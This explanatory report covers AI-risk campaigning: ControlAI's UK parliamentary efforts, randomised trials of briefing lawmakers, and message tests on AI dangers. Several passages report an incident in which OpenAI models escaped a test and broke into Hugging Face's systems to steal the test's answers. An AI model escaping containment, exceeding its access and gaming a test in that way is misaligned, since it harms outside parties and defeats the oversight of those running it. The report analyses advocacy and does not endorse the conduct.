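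In March 2026, a cross-party group of ControlAI's supporters proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had called for regulation of superintelligence in a December 2025 article, led the group. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it.

The amendment would have allowed a minister to take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular drills. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. Westminster Brief's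 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the amendment's full text.

MPs debated the amendment with many others on 16 June 2026 but didn't vote on it. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted on only three amendments, all on other subjects, and rejected all three. The bill then passed the Commons without the shutdown powers and moved to the Lords. Peers were still proposing amendments in August, so a supporter there could propose the powers again.

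On 8 September Sobel introduced a more ambitious measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

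The bill's second reading was set for 13 November, but the bill had little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, which an individual lawmaker introduces without the government's backing. Such bills rarely get enough parliamentary time to pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Lawmakers often use them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

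The government has not settled on an alternative. In July a minister told the Lords about a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth and about the AI Security Institute's work, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as wanting to lead on the issue but unable to agree on how far its rules should go. Burnham has appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that this was significant. However, the minister might equally use the role to promote the industry.

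ControlAI has therefore reached the fifth rung of the ladder (lawmakers raising an issue in the legislature) several times in under two years, but it has not reached the sixth.

### Who meets the ministers

AI companies concentrate on the people who write the government's bills. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters in official disclosures covering late 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one in the same period. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the industry and its supporters had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

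The gap exists partly because ControlAI targeted backbenchers and peers, who don't have to disclose such meetings. The 530 meetings were also spread over more than 50 organisations, so a typical organisation had perhaps ten. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office. Even so, ministers hear from the industry far more often than from its critics, and 125 signatures from other lawmakers do little to change that.

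### How much credit ControlAI deserves

Signing a statement takes little effort, and this one is milder than ControlAI's description of it. The word "extinction" appears only in a sentence about what scientists and executives have said, so a lawmaker who thinks they are mistaken could still sign honestly. García Martínez replies that the staff and MPs who first saw the text predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing that word, and that outsiders can at least verify a public position.

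The signatories' later actions are better evidence. Only 11 MPs co-sponsored the shutdown amendment, at most a quarter of the MPs who had signed the statement. But more than 70 Westminster lawmakers signed the September letter, which asked for an outright ban. Even if some of them had never signed the statement, a large part of ControlAI's supporters have backed a much more demanding request. They still risked little, since the government did not intend to pass the bill.

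Backbenchers and peers can't make a government act. ControlAI responds that politicians will spend effort on a problem only once they know about it and know that their colleagues do too. Backbenchers can also become ministers, and several of ControlAI's supporters are former ministers, including Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI. It is reasonable to expect that wide support among lawmakers will eventually lead ministers to act, but so far they have not.

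Outside events could explain some of the campaign's success. García Martínez acknowledges this, citing sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. The MI5 warning came in late 2025, when support was growing quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) linked the letter to Burnham with Coxon's warning. Within days Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence, according to *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026).

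The events of July and September came too late to explain the first 125 signatures. They could have helped the letter, although ControlAI had announced the bill by 7 September and must have been planning it for some time. Deepfakes and the general progress of AI are harder to rule out as explanations. ControlAI wrote to all lawmakers, so there is no comparison group. It could have approached a randomly chosen half first and counted how many of the other half spoke about superintelligence in the meantime, much as researchers have done in randomised trials of lobbying.

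Canada provides weaker evidence on whether the briefings work. One ControlAI employee there met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk at which Miotti and a colleague testified. ControlAI credits its own work for the hearings. If it is right, the method doesn't depend on anything specific to the UK Parliament. But AI was also advancing during the Canadian briefings, so news about AI may have prompted the hearings instead.

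Frightening language may also make people ControlAI will need later trust it less. García Martínez argues that softening the message would be dishonest, that the warning comes from experts rather than from ControlAI, and that lawmakers trust people who are candid about what they don't know. Many lawmakers signed despite the wording, but their signatures are not evidence of how it affected the other half of those who took a meeting. García Martínez says parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing a waste of time, so ControlAI would probably not find out if it had put some of them off for good.

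## Randomised trials of briefing and lobbying lawmakers

ControlAI can count the lawmakers who signed its statement after a briefing, but it can't tell how many of them would have signed without one. Researchers have addressed this problem by choosing at random which lawmakers to brief. None of their trials concerned AI, but most recorded what lawmakers later did in public, whereas trials of emails often measure only opens and clicks.

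### A briefing on veterans' bills

The trial most like ControlAI's briefings took place in a state legislature in the American South. For *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), the political scientist Adam Zelizer worked there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 bills and asked 76 legislators for a meeting, and all of them agreed. He briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills, explaining what they would change and how much they would cost. Each meeting took about 15 minutes.

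The main outcome was cosponsorship, which means publicly adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had explained to them and 8.1% of those he had not. This increase of 5.4 percentage points, or over 60%, is too large to attribute to chance.

Zelizer explained bills 304 times, and 41 cosponsorships followed. At the rate for unexplained bills, about 25 of those would have happened anyway, so the briefings produced about 16. A campaign without a comparison group would have credited its briefings with all 41. ControlAI's count is probably less inflated than that, because few lawmakers would come across its statement without contact from the campaign.

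Gaining one cosponsorship took about 20 explanations of a bill. Each meeting covered four bills, so Zelizer needed only about five meetings per cosponsorship, but a campaign with a single bill would have to brief about 20 legislators to gain one supporter.

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to agree with the bill's sponsor, judging by how many of the sponsor's other bills they had cosponsored. A briefing made hardly any difference among legislators with little in common with the sponsor, but it raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7% among those with an average amount in common, and the increase was larger still among close allies. Zelizer did not randomise who agreed with whom, so this pattern is less certain than the main result.

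Legislators do seem to have responded to the content of the briefings. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. The sponsor later corrected the bill, and 93% of the legislators who had not heard the criticism voted for it. Support was 17 points lower among those who had. This is only one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the event, but if legislators had merely been responding to a friendly visit, support for this bill should have risen too.

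### How one lawmaker's view spreads

Most legislators in this statehouse shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* combined the trial with a repeat from the following year and found that a briefing also influenced the recipient's officemates. A briefing raised the recipient's cosponsorship by 4.5 points and an unbriefed officemate's by 3.5 points, so about eight officemates followed for every ten legislators persuaded directly. When both received a briefing on the same bill, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the sum of the two separate effects.

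The officemates took longer to act. Zelizer held the first year's briefings between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session of about fourteen weeks. According to *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019), the briefed legislators began adding their names to bills around week eight or nine, and their officemates around week ten or twelve. The officemates also followed only on bills that reached the floor, where the effect was 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 points on bills that failed in committee. Legislators seem to turn to a colleague when they will soon have to vote.

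The figure of eight in ten is uncertain because both effects behind it have wide margins of error. Zelizer put it at six in ten in a podcast interview, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022). *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer, 2018) also reports an odd result from the second year, when an outside advocate briefed some of the legislators. The briefed legislators' cosponsorship rose by 0.7 points, but their officemates' rose by 4.4. People can't easily pass on a conviction they don't have, so some of the apparent spread between officemates is probably due to chance.

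Other studies disagree about how much legislators influence each other. One used the lottery that assigns offices in Congress and found no important influence between neighbours, but these neighbours need not be friends. Christian Fong of the University of Michigan, whom Grossmann also interviewed, studied members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session. Colleagues who usually cosponsored such a member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. Fong attributes this to the new committee member becoming better informed and existing allies noticing.

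This gives some support to ControlAI's habit of asking each lawmaker for introductions to colleagues. A campaign might do better to brief several lawmakers who already work together than to spread the same number of meetings across a parliament. It gives less support to the idea that a long list of signatories will by itself win over strangers.

### The same information from a lobbyist

Zelizer worked for the legislators' own caucus, whereas ControlAI is an outside advocacy group. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested what difference that makes in four experiments with three lobbyists in two states. Lobbying did not make legislators more supportive in any of the experiments.

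The first experiment was the second-year trial in the Southern legislature, which covered 81 legislators and 16 new chances to cosponsor. Some legislators heard about bills from the caucus staffer and others from the advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned there and knew many of the members. Both gave the same information face to face. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect.

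The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a full-time legislature. The lobbyists wanted support for items in the state budget, which legislators can't cosponsor, so the outcome was whether legislators posted support on Twitter. A lobbyist for a private college emailed about 210 legislators, asking them to post in support of student aid and building grants, and attached a page of research on one of the two. The lobbyist did the same a year later, but also sent the research by mail. Legislators supported an item 2.4% of the time if they never received the research on it, 3.2% if they received it in one year and 1.2% if they received it in both. In the last experiment, the president of an association of colleges emailed some of 196 legislators and not the others. Nobody in either group posted anything.

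Camp and colleagues conclude that information can change legislators' positions but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. That is plausible, but their evidence is thin. Only the first experiment compared a lobbyist with a staffer, and the two groups had just 24 and 29 legislators. The gap between them was 3.7 points in Zelizer's supplementary figures, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. The Twitter experiments could have detected a big effect, but not one of a point or two on something that legislators almost never do.

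Camp and colleagues summarise earlier trials of lobbying, which had mixed results. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although calls from constituents may have. In another, lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner. Lobbying the same people in the capitol building had no effect. Camp and colleagues' own results fit those for the employee's phone call and the lobbying in the capitol. The positive results came from a staffer, a voter and a dinner companion, all people whom legislators had some reason to trust or listen to.

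Timing may also help explain the null results. The bills already existed and, in the Northern state, were close to a vote. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help draft a bill or persuade the few people who decide whether it moves forward.

### Voters' opinions and research findings

Lawmakers also respond to learning what their voters think. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the other half to vote in line with opinion in their district.

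This outcome is a recorded vote, which is more impressive than a click or a cosponsorship. But New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2015) reanalysed the data to allow for legislators sharing the results with each other, and estimated that the true effect was nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016) then published a correction for a coding error, so the larger estimate is best ignored.

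Giving legislators polls of their districts can also backfire, because it moves them towards their voters' views, which may differ from the campaign's. Most Americans favour AI safety standards, so polling should help a campaign for those. A campaign for a complete ban would need to check the local figures before sharing them.

The trial that came closest to measuring a change in policy involved Brazilian mayors, who can put many policies into effect themselves. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. When the researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the comparison group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the share sending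 reminders by about 10 percentage points.

About 330 mayors attended a 45-minute talk, and perhaps 34 more municipalities sent out letters as a result. That is a large effect for such a short talk, although the increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 percentage points. The municipalities' tax officials, who had not attended, also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that they had learned about them from the mayors or the mayors' printed summaries.

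Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an easy case. The letters were cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and mayors wanted the revenue. A trusted association of municipalities hosted the session, and researchers from well-known universities backed it. The trial also did not test whether the mayors would have responded to a recommendation with no research attached.

Another trial shows that a stream of emails may achieve little. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) tested SCOPE, a method in which researchers email legislators fact sheets on subjects that legislative staff have been asking about. Over about a year of the COVID-19 pandemic, 3,034 state legislators on health committees were sent up to 75 emails each, and 1,016 others got none. The researchers then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases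 associated with research.

Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more posts containing such phrases. They averaged 1.59 of these posts each over 16 months, compared with 1.36 for the other legislators. Scott and colleagues estimate that the emails led to 789 extra posts, which is about one for every 290 emails. The search did not capture what a post argued or whether it was accurate, so a post that misused a study to attack public health advice would have counted as a success. But posts about producing or sharing new research were 69% less frequent among the legislators who got the emails (the paper's abstract gives 31%, apparently by misreading a ratio of 0.31).

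### How far the results apply to AI risk

The trials suggest that a briefing can cause a lawmaker to act, but that the effect is usually modest. A briefing on extinction risk differs from one on veterans' bills in several ways, some of which could make it more effective and others less.

The clearest reason to expect smaller effects from lobbying for a ban on superintelligence is the size of the request. Cosponsoring a veterans' bill offends almost nobody, and the state where Zelizer worked had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans. Even there, a bill to help student officers keep their scholarships failed, probably because it would have cost the state about $200,000 a year. A ban on superintelligence would cost far more, and some of the world's richest companies would oppose it. Zelizer told Grossmann that legislators would probably influence each other much less on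 contested, prominent issues, because they would already know more about them. Signing ControlAI's statement is a small request like those in the trials, so the results are a better guide to whether lawmakers will sign it than to whether they will vote for a ban.

Lawmakers' unfamiliarity with AI could make briefings either more or less effective. In Zelizer's account, legislators hold back from bills they don't understand, and information helps by removing some of their doubt. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met knew little about AI, so briefings could remove a lot of doubt. But an adviser can tell a legislator exactly what a scholarship bill would cost, and Hjort and colleagues could tell mayors that reminder letters had raised tax payments by about 12%. Nobody can give lawmakers a measured effect for a treaty on superintelligence, and experts disagree about how likely extinction is, so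 a briefing may teach lawmakers about AI without making them more certain what to do.

If Camp and colleagues are right about lobbyists, lawmakers will also trust ControlAI less because it is an outside campaign. Quoting the 2023 extinction statement may help its advisers overcome this distrust. A trial could compare their usual briefing with one in which they argue on their own authority. It could also test whether lawmakers trust the same briefing more when it comes from a parliamentary group or a legislature's research staff.

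The null results on lobbying provide little evidence about agenda-setting. All the bills in those experiments were already drafted, and the lobbyists were trying to get more lawmakers to sign on. A campaign on a new subject first needs one lawmaker willing to introduce a bill and a few who will speak for it. ControlAI's bill, for example, needed only one MP to introduce it. If a briefing turned one lawmaker in 20 into a committed sponsor and had no effect on the other 19, it would look weak in a trial that averaged over all 20, yet it might be the campaign's most useful meeting.

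ControlAI could still measure what its briefings add by making a random half of the lawmakers who accept a meeting wait three months for it, then comparing the number of signatures from each half just before the delayed briefings begin. A few dozen lawmakers in each half would be enough to detect the effect if the briefings account for most of the signatures. If the true effect is closer to the 5 percentage points in Zelizer's trial, each half would need around 700 lawmakers, which is more than the whole House of Commons.

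## Message tests comparing extinction, jobs, children and a real incident

Lawmakers have more reason to act on a briefing if their voters also care about the issue, so campaigners want to know which messages about AI would move voters to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to choose between messages about AI's dangers, and the messages about extinction came last. The following summer, a research firm tested scripts on groups of conservatives and liberals. Conservatives and liberals both took catastrophic risk more seriously after hearing about something an AI system had already done.

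### How 18 messages ranked

For the October test, a team from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations surveyed 1,063 Americans online. The team tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes.

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which was the least. A message scores above zero if people pick it as best more often than worst, and a theme's "potential to mobilise" is the average score of its three messages. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough to measure small differences in popularity.

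| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
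| Extinction | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth of six |

According to the paper's abstract, extinction was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It did slightly better than that in the detailed results, ranking worst or second-worst in most groups but fourth among the youngest adults.

Trippenbach's test ranked 18 messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how much any of them would achieve. The ranking could be the same whether all of the messages led many people to write to lawmakers or none did, so a message that finished last could still be worth using. Some evidence suggests that material on catastrophic risk can persuade people when they see it on its own. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on such material, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal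 regulation. Those figures are probably too high, because people were reporting their own changes in attitude and could easily guess what the material was for.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. One of the mental health messages, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A poor extinction message could have had a similar effect. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, and they kept the messages similar in length to make the comparison fair. But they were already arguing before the test that extinction warnings don't work, and a group that believes in such warnings might have written better ones.

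The biggest weakness is that respondents only said what would make them act, and the survey didn't test whether they would, for example by asking them to sign a petition. The team's focus groups suggest this matters for the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks that way might pick the jobs message in a survey, then look for a training course instead of writing to a representative.

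### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI, so each relies on research into other topics.

The first explanation, that people avoid thinking about death, fits the paper's own results badly. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they play down the message or cling to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of conversations about cancer and of advertising. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in large numbers, did better than the extinction messages. People evidently will also pay attention to a death connected with AI. The paper shows that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine,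 a 16-year-old from California, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low since 2021, apart from a small peak when the 2023 extinction statement came out.

Another explanation, that people underestimate exponential growth, has only a weak connection to the survey. Experiments since the 1970s have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it stops people from seeing how quickly AI could become dangerous if it began to improve itself. The bias could explain why a long forecast such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, feels unrealistic to many readers, but people can reject a one-line message about extinction without estimating a growth rate.

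The last explanation, lack of personal reference, fits the ranking best. People remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and most people have a job or know a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The underlying research is mainly about memory, though, and people may remember a message without acting on it. Non-parents also ranked the children theme second, so a message doesn't have to be about the respondent's own family to rank well. Trippenbach and colleagues would probably reply that non-parents can still relate to the theme because they remember being teenagers.

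A simpler explanation is that many respondents did not believe AI would cause extinction. The paper cites research in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. People have little reason to sign a petition about something they think won't happen, even if they are comfortable with the subject of death. All four explanations predict that extinction would come last, so the ranking doesn't show which ones are right. But they imply different remedies. Campaigners should talk about something else if people avoid the subject of death, but could look for better evidence if people find the danger implausible.

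### A British trial with a real petition

Extinction also came last in a trial in Britain that came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These figures come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur who argues against opening with extinction.

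The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the other harms against the highest one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The index gives the order of the harms and the relative gaps between them, but the absolute difference between extinction and jobs could be large or small.

More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so at least some of the willingness was genuine. That figure covers everyone in the trial, whichever harm they had read about. Social Change Lab planned for eight groups in its funding proposal, published as Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept to that, each group had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a gap between groups of about eight percentage points in the share who signed, but not much less. Social Change Lab also wrote that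 the main risk of such research is that messages may work in a controlled setting but fail to mobilise anyone outside it.

The British and American tests disagree about jobs, which came first in one and well behind the environment in the other. The two countries also differ in how well they protect workers. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, and Social Change Lab did not test harm to children as a separate theme, so neither test compares messages about children with messages about data centres. Extinction came last in both tests, and because they used different methods in different countries, that result is more credible than it would be from either test alone.

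The forum post argues that the same pattern appears in real behaviour. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project ended soon afterwards. The comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and a data centre next door affects people's water and electricity bills.

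The march is also weak evidence that present-day harms draw more people than extinction does. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organisers included Pull the Plug, a new group focused on existing harms, and each group supplied about half of the marchers. Present-day harms therefore drew roughly 150 people, about as many as extinction did. The Pennsylvania petition may have succeeded because it opposed a single local project that residents could stop, which neither half of the march did.

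### Dial tests before and after a real incident

By the summer of 2026, campaigners had a new example. OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Newsletters such as MF Strategies' *The Impact* covered the incident. A set of dial tests happened to run both before and after the full story came out.

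Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results of the firm's message tests. Engagious held a first round on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm also works with Axios and the research company Sago to hold monthly focus groups with voters who switched from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, as Sago's *Swing Voters Project, August 2025* (2025) describes.

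The script in both rounds began with problems people already worry about, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. In July, it argued for taking catastrophic risks seriously by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as far-fetched scaremongering.

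Engagious recommends telling the story in this order:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face incident.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to control others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. **Government action:** a short list of specific rules.

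This is useful advice for a speech, but there is little evidence for it. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the tests or how many people took part. Focus groups usually have six to ten members, so if each round had one group of each kind, perhaps 24 to 40 people took part in it. With groups that small, a few talkative or unusually anxious members could change the result. Engagious was looking for a story in favour of "safety guardrails", which suggests that its client wants regulation.

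Other things besides the incident also changed between July and August. Engagious dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, because users didn't think it had made them dumber, and replaced it with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. That admission might have made some sceptics more receptive even without the Hugging Face incident. News about AI could also have changed people's views between the two rounds, and the rounds may have drawn different kinds of people.

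The incident is the most likely cause, since it replaced the part of the script that had failed and participants talked about it afterwards. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either the company heads' warnings or the incident, with and without the line about science fiction. Engagious had guessed before July that people needed to hear about current problems first, and it doesn't report testing any other order, such as starting with catastrophic risk. The tests therefore support putting a real example before the future risks, but they don't show that jobs and children have to come before both.

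Campaigners also risk overstating what the incident proves. It shows that a company can lose control of an AI system during a test and that the system can then harm an outsider. But stealing test answers is far less serious than causing human extinction, and a listener who accepts that AI might cause a catastrophe may still not believe it could cause extinction. Engagious reports on "catastrophic risks", which in its script include people misusing AI.

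Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This result might encourage campaigners more than it should, because a client who wants regulation has little reason to commission the strongest case against it, and the industry can afford to write and test its own.

### Company heads as messengers

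ControlAI's advisers show British lawmakers that the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction, and many of those lawmakers later signed a statement that mentions extinction. The conservatives Engagious studied were much less impressed by such warnings.

Distrust of the industry probably explains part of this. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. People's opinions of an executive also affect how they see the company. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* from May 2026, views of the chatbot Grok depended less on the product than on how people already felt about its owner, Elon Musk. People may judge a warning from Musk the same way, and a script with three executives is more likely to include someone a listener dislikes.

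However, Engagious never had anyone else deliver the July warning. Conservatives might have rejected it from a scientist or a general too, because it was a prediction and they wanted an example. British lawmakers also saw the executives' names alongside those of scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, and could ask the advisers questions. The tests show only that the names of three executives didn't persuade a few groups of American conservatives, not that the names put anyone off.

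A larger survey helps to separate the speaker from the words. For Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without saying who had written them. The institute opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, though some respondents complained that the survey was biased in the industry's favour. These were the results for American voters:

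| Source of the quotation | What it argues | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should use moral judgement | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI | The US should cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
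| Marc Andreessen, an investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Since voters didn't know who was speaking, the low scores for Altman and Andreessen can't be due to their reputations, and voters were lukewarm about the optimism itself. None of the three industry quotations was a warning, so the survey doesn't show how voters would rate an unattributed warning from Altman. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's modest claim about science, compared with 31% for Andreessen's much grander one, which suggests that the industry has a better message available than the one Engagious tested.

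The Pope's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because almost nobody opposes moral judgement. Hawley's quotation is more useful to a campaigner because 44% of voters agreed with it even though it makes an angry and specific accusation about workers.

### Specific rules and "more regulation"

Engagious found that what a campaign asks for matters as well as what it warns about. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation" as an idea, but after hearing about the risks they grudgingly accepted specific rules. The script proposed six:

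- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass their own AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would get more say over data centres.

Liberals supported these rules too, although some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. Conservatives worried more about China. Some of the men objected that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. This is encouraging for campaigns that want a treaty, because it makes a common objection to regulation a reason to negotiate, but it is the opinion of only a fraction of the men in a few focus groups.

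Toscano and Stone's survey is consistent with the preference for specific rules. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Only 62% agreed with the more general idea that states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI. These questions also differ in subject, so the gap is only weak evidence that people prefer specific rules. A proper test would describe the same policy to one group as a specific duty and to another as "more regulation".

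### Whether to lead with extinction

Most of this evidence favours opening with present-day harms when the audience is the public. Some critics also blame the extinction message for campaigners' lack of a mass movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people focused on existential risk raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action. The article links this to an attack on Sam Altman's home in the spring of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligence. A single attack is poor evidence of how a message affects millions of people, but it is clearly a bad plan to frighten people without giving them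 something lawful to do.

The best reply from campaigners who lead with extinction is that a softer message may lead to the wrong rules. Voters angry about chatbots harming children will want age limits and parental controls, but a company could comply with all of these rules and keep building superintelligence. Lawmakers could then say they had dealt with AI, and campaigners would have used up years of public attention on laws that don't address the largest danger.

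Trippenbach and colleagues concede much of this. They write that campaigns on immediate harms could stop at symbolic measures that calm the public without making governments any more able to control AI. They hope that concern about nearer harms will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction.

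*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* later offers a closer precedent, the Online Safety Act, which the UK passed after the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father campaigned about what Instagram had shown her. The Act covered far more than the content that prompted it, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. This shows that a law can reach beyond the original harm, but the Act is still about online safety, and nothing in its history suggests that it will come to limit superintelligence.

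American state laws are also weak evidence for the softer route. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, that requires leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois followed with safety laws for advanced AI, and the Illinois law requires yearly independent audits. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for rules like these. However, SB 53 came a year after the veto of a stronger bill that would have required safety testing before release, so it looks more like a second attempt at the same goal than a result of public anger about chatbots. The forum post's author believes that narrow harms can lead to rules for advanced AI but reasonably calls the claim "unproven".

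Some campaigners also dispute that talk of extinction puts people off. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told content creators in Berkeley that when he says "I think we might all die" to strangers in bars and airports, they want to hear more. The line is a good way to start a conversation, but like the surveys, his account doesn't show that people go on to act.

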